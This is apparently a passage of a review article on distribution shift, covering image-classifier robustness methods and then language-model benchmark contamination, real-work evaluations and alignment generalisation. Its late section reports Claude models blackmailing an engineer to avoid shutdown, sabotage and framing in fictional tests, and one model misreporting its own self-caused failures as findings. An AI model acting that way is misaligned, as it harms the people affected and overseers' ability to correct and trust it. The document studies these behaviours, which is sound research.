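Last-layer retraining takes minutes and needs group labels only for the small held-out set. The comparison slightly favours this method because it learns from validation examples that group DRO used only for tuning. The 74.9% for ordinary training on Waterbirds is also 11 points above what Sagawa and colleagues got after tuning, so part of a method's apparent gain can come from a weak baseline.

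Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network's features no longer identified the vehicle reliably. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to shortcuts (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

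### Invariant risk minimisation

Both methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs only training data from several environments, such as hospitals, and a record of which environment each example came from. IRM assumes that some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and that shortcuts don't.

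The standard illustration is Colored MNIST, which is specified in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of training images but only 10% of test images.

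IRM looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. A red digit has an 80% chance of one label in the first environment and a 90% chance in the second, so no single prediction from colour is best in both. For shape the chance is 75% in both. In practice, developers minimise the average over environments of

R_e + λ × ‖gradient of R_e with respect to the last layer‖²,

where R_e is the loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero when no small change to the last layer would lower the loss in that environment. The penalty therefore disappears only if one last layer is best everywhere. On Colored MNIST, the IRM network did worse than an ordinary one in the training environments but better in the test environment.

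Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even with unlimited data. In their model, each input combines invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. Both kinds of feature are normally distributed within each class. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and the classifier is also linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. When there are the same number or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features.

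With too few training environments, invariant risk minimization (IRM) can mistake a combination of environmental features for an invariant one. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and two environmental features have class averages of 1 and 2 times the label in one environment and 2 and 1 times the label in the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 3 times the label in both environments, so IRM can't distinguish it from a truly invariant feature. The sum also looks better than an invariant feature that averages 1 times the label, because it predicts the label with 98% accuracy rather than 84%. But in a new environment where the averages are −1 and −2 times the label, a classifier based on the sum is right only 2% of the time. A third training environment with both averages at 1 times the label would have exposed the problem, because the sum would average 2 times the label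 there instead of 3. In photographs, the features that vary between environments far outnumber the environments available to developers.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear networks, some classifier does almost perfectly on the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on training data, but acts like an ordinary classifier on inputs from sufficiently different environments. The objective does almost nothing to rule out this classifier, though the theorem doesn't show that training will produce it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant features even on very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

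### DomainBed and the choice of a model

Dozens of methods for making models work in new environments appeared in the 2010s, each tested under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Its software, DomainBed, trains a model on all but one of a dataset's environments and tests it on the one left out. In PACS, for example, the environments are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried every method with 20 random choices of settings for each left-out environment and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

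The table gives average OOD accuracy for five of the nine methods, under three ways of choosing among the trained networks. CORAL makes the means and covariances of the features similar across environments.

| | Chosen on held-out data from the training environments | Chosen by leaving out one training environment at a time | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
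| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the networks. Their ordinary training also beat the best published result on PACS, 85.7% to 84.5%, probably because they used a larger network, varied image alterations during training and careful tuning. They point out that the other methods might also have scored higher in their original papers with the same improvements.

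How researchers chose among trained networks often affected accuracy more than the training method did. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, all nine methods scored between 46.1% and 49.3% when the networks were chosen using data from the training environments. Using labels from the target environment instead raised the score for ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a fair test, since developers wouldn't have those labels, but it shows that training had already produced better networks than the ones chosen using data from the training environments.

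Colored MNIST shows why. When the hidden environment is the one where colour is usually wrong, a network that relies on colour scores 85% on held-out training data, and one that relies on shape scores at most 75%. A developer who picks the network with the higher score therefore discards the one IRM is supposed to find. With networks chosen this way, IRM averaged 51.8% across the three choices of hidden environment, and ordinary training averaged 52.0%. Choosing with target labels raised these averages to 70.2% and 58.5% respectively. This dataset accounts for IRM's small lead in the last column of the table. On the other six datasets, even with target labels, IRM averaged about 69% and ordinary training about 71%.

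Choosing a method's settings by leaving out one training environment at a time assumes that the target differs from the training environments roughly as they differ from each other. This assumption is often more realistic than assuming no difference, but the procedure did worse in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that any such rule requires an assumption about the target.

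Later comparisons mostly support the DomainBed result. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and matched or exceeded more complicated methods on five DomainBed datasets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of ordinary training on pooled data a persistent puzzle. It gives theoretical reasons for using information about which environment an input comes from. This information can help when the same input tends to have different labels in different environments.

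Small leads in published tables can also reverse when the methods are rerun. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores on Terra Incognita of 47.6% for CORAL and 46.1% for ordinary training, but in its own reruns CORAL scored 41.6% and ordinary training 49.0%. On PACS, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists comparison scores of 83.5% for IRM, 85.5% for ordinary training and 86.2% for CORAL.

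### Shifts from real applications

Recognising cartoons after training on photographs is a somewhat artificial task, since anyone who needed to do it could collect some cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In iWildCam, it is to identify 182 animal species in pictures from new camera traps. The score for iWildCam is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species, then averages over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

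| | Tumour slides (accuracy) | Camera traps (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ID | 93.2% | 47.0 |
| Ordinary training, OOD | 70.3% | 31.0 |
| CORAL, OOD | 59.5% | 32.8 |
| IRM, OOD | 64.2% | 15.1 |
| Group DRO, OOD | 68.4% | 23.9 |

On the tumour slides, out-of-distribution scores varied between repeated runs with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, so the ranking there is uncertain. But none of the three special methods came close to closing the gap on either task. Group DRO clearly helped on only one of the ten datasets, CivilComments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The shift in that dataset was the kind Group DRO is designed for, a change in the mix of groups already present in training.

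A drop like that from 93.2% to 70.3% could be partly due to harder slides at the new hospital. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked for this by adding target examples to the training set and testing on the target again. For satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with these examples and 32.3% without them, so the low accuracy was not due only to harder images. The ten datasets don't show how often real shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which it hardly fell.

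Generative classifiers have since scored much higher on slides from a new hospital, and pretrained networks have improved scores on the camera traps.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Most developers now start from a pretrained network. They can fine-tune all its parameters on their own task, or train only a new last layer, a method called linear probing. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts.

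| | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves those of other inputs almost unchanged, but the model applies the same last layer to both. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already produced this feature. The last layer multiplies it by a number v, which starts at 0. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing changes only v and arrives at 1, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning changes both v and the feature, but the feature's coefficient on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in training. With very small steps, training ends with v at about 0.79 and the feature at about 1.27x₁ + x₂. The output is then about x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct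 on the training data but about 21% too low for inputs where only x₂ is nonzero.

Linear probing before fine-tuning helps because, if the linear head v already has the right value when fine-tuning begins, there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact. In real networks, probing first made the features change 10 to 100 times less. Stopping fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning beats linear probing out of distribution when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small, as on CIFAR-10.1.

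Another remedy is to average the network's parameters from before and after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT and compute

new parameters = (1 − α) × original parameters + α × fine-tuned parameters.

Averaging a fine-tuned network's parameters with those of the original network works because accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. Averaging two unrelated networks normally gives one that is no better than random. The method assumes that the original network handles the shift better, that the fine-tuned network handles the task better, and that a mixture can keep much of both strengths.

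Even linear probing, which fits only a last layer to CLIP's features, raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, with α setting the fine-tuned model's share. With α at 0.5, it raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On the WILDS camera traps, it gained 6.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in fine-tuning settings had large effects on accuracy under shift that in-distribution accuracy didn't reveal. The best α is hard to choose for the same reason, but 0.5 was close to the best value in most of their experiments. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT also helps language models solve more mathematics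 problems when they get several attempts.

Comparisons of robustness between training methods depend on when training stops. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, compared fine-tuned networks with networks that learned from scratch while copying a pretrained network's attention maps, which record how it combines parts of an image. The networks that copied attention maps kept a smaller share of their accuracy under natural shifts. But a stopping rule based on in-distribution accuracy had ended their training early, and when Ponnock trained them to the end, the gap nearly closed in two of three cases. However, earlier studies that Ponnock cites found that out-of-distribution performance got worse late in training.

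In *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that networks robust to one degree of shift may fail at another. They also found that CLIP can be sensitive to very small shifts in tasks that are new to it.

### Updating the model on incoming data

Test-time adaptation updates a network during use, with unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. The simplest version recalculates the averages that many networks use to standardise their internal values. If a new scanner makes every slide brighter, subtracting the new average removes the difference.

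Other versions also train the network to be more confident. They minimise the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where p(y) is the probability the network gives to label y. A prediction of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. Lowering the entropy pushes the network towards the answer it already prefers. This helps if most of those answers are right, but if they are wrong, it reinforces the mistakes. Without target labels, developers can't directly tell which is happening.

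The method also assumes that the incoming inputs share one systematic shift. If half of them come from a scanner that is too bright and half from one that is equally too dark, the average is unchanged and subtracting it corrects neither. Consistent with this, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that adaptation improved results on Camelyon17, where each test set comes from a single hospital, but not on WILDS satellite images or cell images, where many environments are mixed together. The method can also fail when a batch has an unusual mix of classes. If a batch contains only tumour slides, subtracting the average can remove part of what distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue.

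A network that adapts to new inputs may get worse at inputs like those it was trained on. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) reports that this loss of in-distribution accuracy can be severe, which matters when users send both kinds of input.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three adaptation methods on CIFAR-10 images under 75 combinations of distortion type and strength. Average accuracy rose by 26 to 28 points for noise and 14 to 15 for blur, but only 7 to 8 for digital distortions and about 5 for simulated weather, which had lowered accuracy less to begin with and so left less to recover. In some conditions, mostly weather, the adapted network did worse than the original. All three methods helped and harmed accuracy under nearly the same conditions, so the distortion mattered more than the choice of method. Before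 using adaptation, developers can compare the adapted and original networks on a small labelled sample of the target data.

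## Language models on new questions and in new situations

The image experiments compare a known training set with a known test set. Nobody can do this for a large language model, which learns from much of the text on the internet and then from further examples of tasks and conversations. Developers can't measure ID accuracy by drawing a fresh sample of everything a model might be asked, and outsiders rarely know what the training data contains, so it is more useful to ask what is new about a particular use.

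| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | An arithmetic problem that nobody has published |
| The wording | "What do we have to do here?" instead of "Extract every mandatory requirement" |
| The task | Reconciling five documents that disagree, after tests on summarising one |
| The setting | Reading a company's email and acting on it, after training in conversations |

The examples of wording and task come from *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, an article by the organisation TAIRC. The article also describes someone asking which documents a regulation requires, when the regulation has changed since the model's training. This is concept shift, because the same question now has a different correct answer.

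### Rebuilding a school arithmetic test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, including 1,319 for testing. Its problems and solutions are on the internet, so a model may have trained on the test problems, which researchers call contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues followed the example of ImageNetV2 and built a second test, GSM1k, to find out how much contamination inflated scores (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

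Paid writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new problem with the same number, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this and a final check. The team kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

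People could hardly tell the two sets apart. When they were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new problems don't seem to be harder.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
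| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

For a model near 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between its two scores is about three points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drops in the first three rows, but it could easily explain the changes in the last three. The ranking changed more than it did on ImageNetV2, where every network lost accuracy but the ranking barely changed. Math-Shepherd was ahead of Claude 3 Opus on the old test and seven points behind on the new one. Tuning to the test is the best explanation for much of the drop on GSM1k, though it explained little of the drop on ImageNetV2.

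Memorised test problems probably explain part of the drop in accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned that text a fairly low probability and still had one of the largest drops, while the Llemma models, whose training text included a few of the test problems, lost almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on problems similar to GSM8K, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it.

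The strongest models may have kept their accuracy because their developers removed test problems from the training data, or because the models had learned arithmetic well enough not to rely on memorised problems. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that has memorised some answers can still solve new problems. The accuracy of Phi-2, a small model, fell by six points, but it still solved half of GSM1k.

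The result for strong models depends somewhat on the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only half a point with the standard prompt, but fell from 90.8% to 87.3% with a different set of worked examples. DeepSeekMath, a small model for mathematics, scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other one. The scoring program marks a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format, which may explain much of that difference.

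### Changing names, numbers and details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-problem test. They also made harder versions with additional conditions, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

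| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names had less effect than new numbers, and the effect of both together was modest. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than their average on the rewritten ones. Gemma's original score was 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the 50 rewritten versions, with a standard deviation of 3 points, while GPT-4o's was almost exactly average. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions of one group of critics. The new problems also had three-digit answers more often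 than the originals, though the models the team checked could add numbers of that size almost perfectly. GSM1k is better evidence that some models had adapted to GSM8K.

Adding irrelevant details caused much larger drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys supplies for $291, and prices were 10% lower last year. When asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview wrongly took off 10%.

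School problems seldom include a number that the solution doesn't need, so using every number is a kind of shortcut feature. It works in ordinary problems and fails when someone adds an unnecessary one. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models a prompt containing eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant detail. Some models did no better, but others improved considerably.

These tests are of little use for judging the models of 2026. GPT-4o had already reached 95% on the problems with new names and numbers in 2024, which leaves hardly any room for improvement. GSM1k was also due to be published by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on it. Current models do well on far harder mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. A model that can solve those problems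 is unlikely to fail because someone changed the numbers in an easier one. Irrelevant details might still mislead it, since a difficult problem need not contain any.

### Familiar patterns and open problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues conjectured that the language models of 2024 could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. They defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and stressed "novel" because novelty distinguishes reasoning from memorisation.

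By that definition, the models of 2026 can reason. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports on an OpenAI model's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between elementary particles. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and another version is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also credits the model with helping to solve long-open mathematical problems. The solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data, so the model can't have repeated it.

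The models are probably combining familiar techniques in new ways, as mathematicians also do, but this is no longer a reason to expect the models to fail on new problems.

The proofs are weaker evidence about how reliably a model answers a new question, because developers can use a proof checker to discard failed attempts. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 1% of independent attempts. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, but a person who asks once and can't check the answer gets a correct one 1% of the time. Current models may succeed far more often than in this example, but a single proof isn't enough to estimate the rate. GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic measured the rate on much easier problems. A model can therefore prove a new theorem and also make a mistake on an ordinary question that a careful person would get right.

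### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' benchmark results with their performance on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards that apply to Epoch's employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

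A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if an employee had handed it in. The models often met the easier requirements, such as suggesting promising research directions, and failed the harder ones, such as turning those directions into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported this as a finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, but it made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

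A month later, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

A combined index can also hide large differences between models. Suppose model A scores 90% on mathematics and 60% on software, and model B scores the reverse. They tie on an index that weights both equally. In a job that is one fifth mathematics and four fifths software, A scores 66% and B scores 84%. Real models differ this way, though less sharply. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index, but 164 and 167 on software alone.

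The mix of skills is probably not the only reason index scores can differ from performance on real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Epoch's tasks also require a model to find the relevant context and exercise judgement, which benchmark questions often don't require.

Epoch's results apply to its own tasks and graders, and the October round had only 11 tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of professional work that covers other fields, including law, finance and chip design. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks but finds it weak at software engineering. An employer choosing between models would learn more from a trial on its own tasks than from a general ranking.

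Success rates can also be far lower when work is judged by a customer's standard. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. At that rate, clients would still reject most of the work.

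### Changes in prompts and code

The people who use a model also change. A university might test a tool with computer scientists and then open it to admissions staff, who make different requests and phrase them differently. Seegmiller and Preum studied such changes in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, a 2026 paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They collected 192 cases in which real prompts differed between time periods, user groups or places. They trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts and tested them on 57,600.

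The average loss of performance was 73%, with especially large losses between groups of users and between places. *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* rightly warns against treating this as a general failure rate, because the figure depends on the study's models, data and definition of loss. It doesn't mean that a commercial chatbot gets 73% fewer answers right when a new group of people starts using it. The size of the loss is less informative than the fact that ordinary differences between users reduced performance, without any attempt to make prompts difficult.

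Rewording the instructions alone can change which model looks best. The same article describes a 2024 study in which Mizrahi and co-authors tested 20 language models on 39 tasks with more than 5,000 paraphrased instructions. In 15 tasks, they found pairs of instructions with roughly the same meaning where models that ranked higher with one instruction tended to rank lower with the other.

Computer code also changes as programmers adopt new libraries and habits. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five code models for seven tasks, including finding defects and repairing programs. They then tested the models on code that differed from the fine-tuning data in syntax, vocabulary, author, date or programming language. A change in syntax lowered accuracy at classifying programs by 12.6%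 to 15.7%.

Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs gave little warning of this. Their AUC stayed below 0.59, not far above the 0.5 that guessing gives. The new images in CIFAR-10.1 were similarly hard to detect. A developer who relies on a detector may therefore miss a shift that matters.

The models' internal features were more informative. Where performance fell, the features of old and new code matched less closely. Shi and colleagues used such measurements to choose which new examples to train on, and improved results on shifted data for all five models in a code-search task. However, these models, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, are far smaller and older than the ones that write code in 2026, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current coding agents.

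### Behaviour learned in alignment training

A model's behaviour can also fail to carry over to new settings. Alignment training aims to make a model act as its developers intend, for instance by refusing to deceive people. Anthropic did this training for its Claude 4 models almost entirely on conversations in which the model could not take actions. When researchers placed these models in fictional companies and gave them access to email and other tools, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

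Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of fixing this. Their test used three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They mostly trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose earlier training text couldn't have described the test because it was collected before the test became public. The amounts of training text below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

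| Added training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

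Training on cases like the test reduced misconduct on the test, provided that the answers explained why the model was behaving well. But it did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice did best in that audit, although its training set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas like the test. Its data was also much less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it.

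The success also depended on the quality of the advice in the training data. Claude drafted the advice and then revised it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training, even though the situations in the training data were just as far from the test.

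Other broad training also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later training that rewarded good answers. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary conversations also made the model improve faster on the test, even though it had no use for the tools in those conversations.

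Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very unlike the test it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. This comparison is less conclusive than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

Language models can also behave differently after the same alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on different documents about how a model should behave, then trained them all on the same examples of good behaviour. In situations the examples didn't cover, the models' values depended on which documents they had been trained on. Similarly, image classifiers trained on the same pictures can differ in whether they rely on an animal's shape or its background.

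These results show that broad training carries over better than narrow training, but they don't show that it carries over everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet and Haiku models and have no systematic evidence of how well their methods will work on more capable models. It would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a model that behaves well in one setting will also behave well in another.

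Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a misconduct rate of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independently drawn scenarios, its true rate of misconduct in scenarios of that kind could still be 0.3%, and the result puts no upper limit on its rate in other kinds of scenario.

### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

Some findings about image classifiers have close counterparts in language models. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its ImageNet score but not its average accuracy under shift. In the same way, training a language model on similar dilemmas improved its results on one alignment test but not on the audit. DomainBed showed that special training methods did little better than ordinary training on images. Yuan and co-authors (2023), cited in TAIRC's article, found the same for text when they tried five robustness methods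 on 20 datasets and saw no significant overall advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison fails where it depends on knowing the training distribution. To calculate effective robustness for a general-purpose language model, for instance, researchers must choose a test whose accuracy stands in for in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more robust. The test must also exclude questions the model has already seen, which is hard to verify when the training data is secret.

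If a regulation changes, a user can paste the new text into a language model's prompt, and the model can answer from it without retraining. An ordinary image classifier whose labels have changed needs new training or a correction to its outputs. However, someone has to notice that the regulation has changed, and a system that looks up documents automatically can still retrieve the old version.
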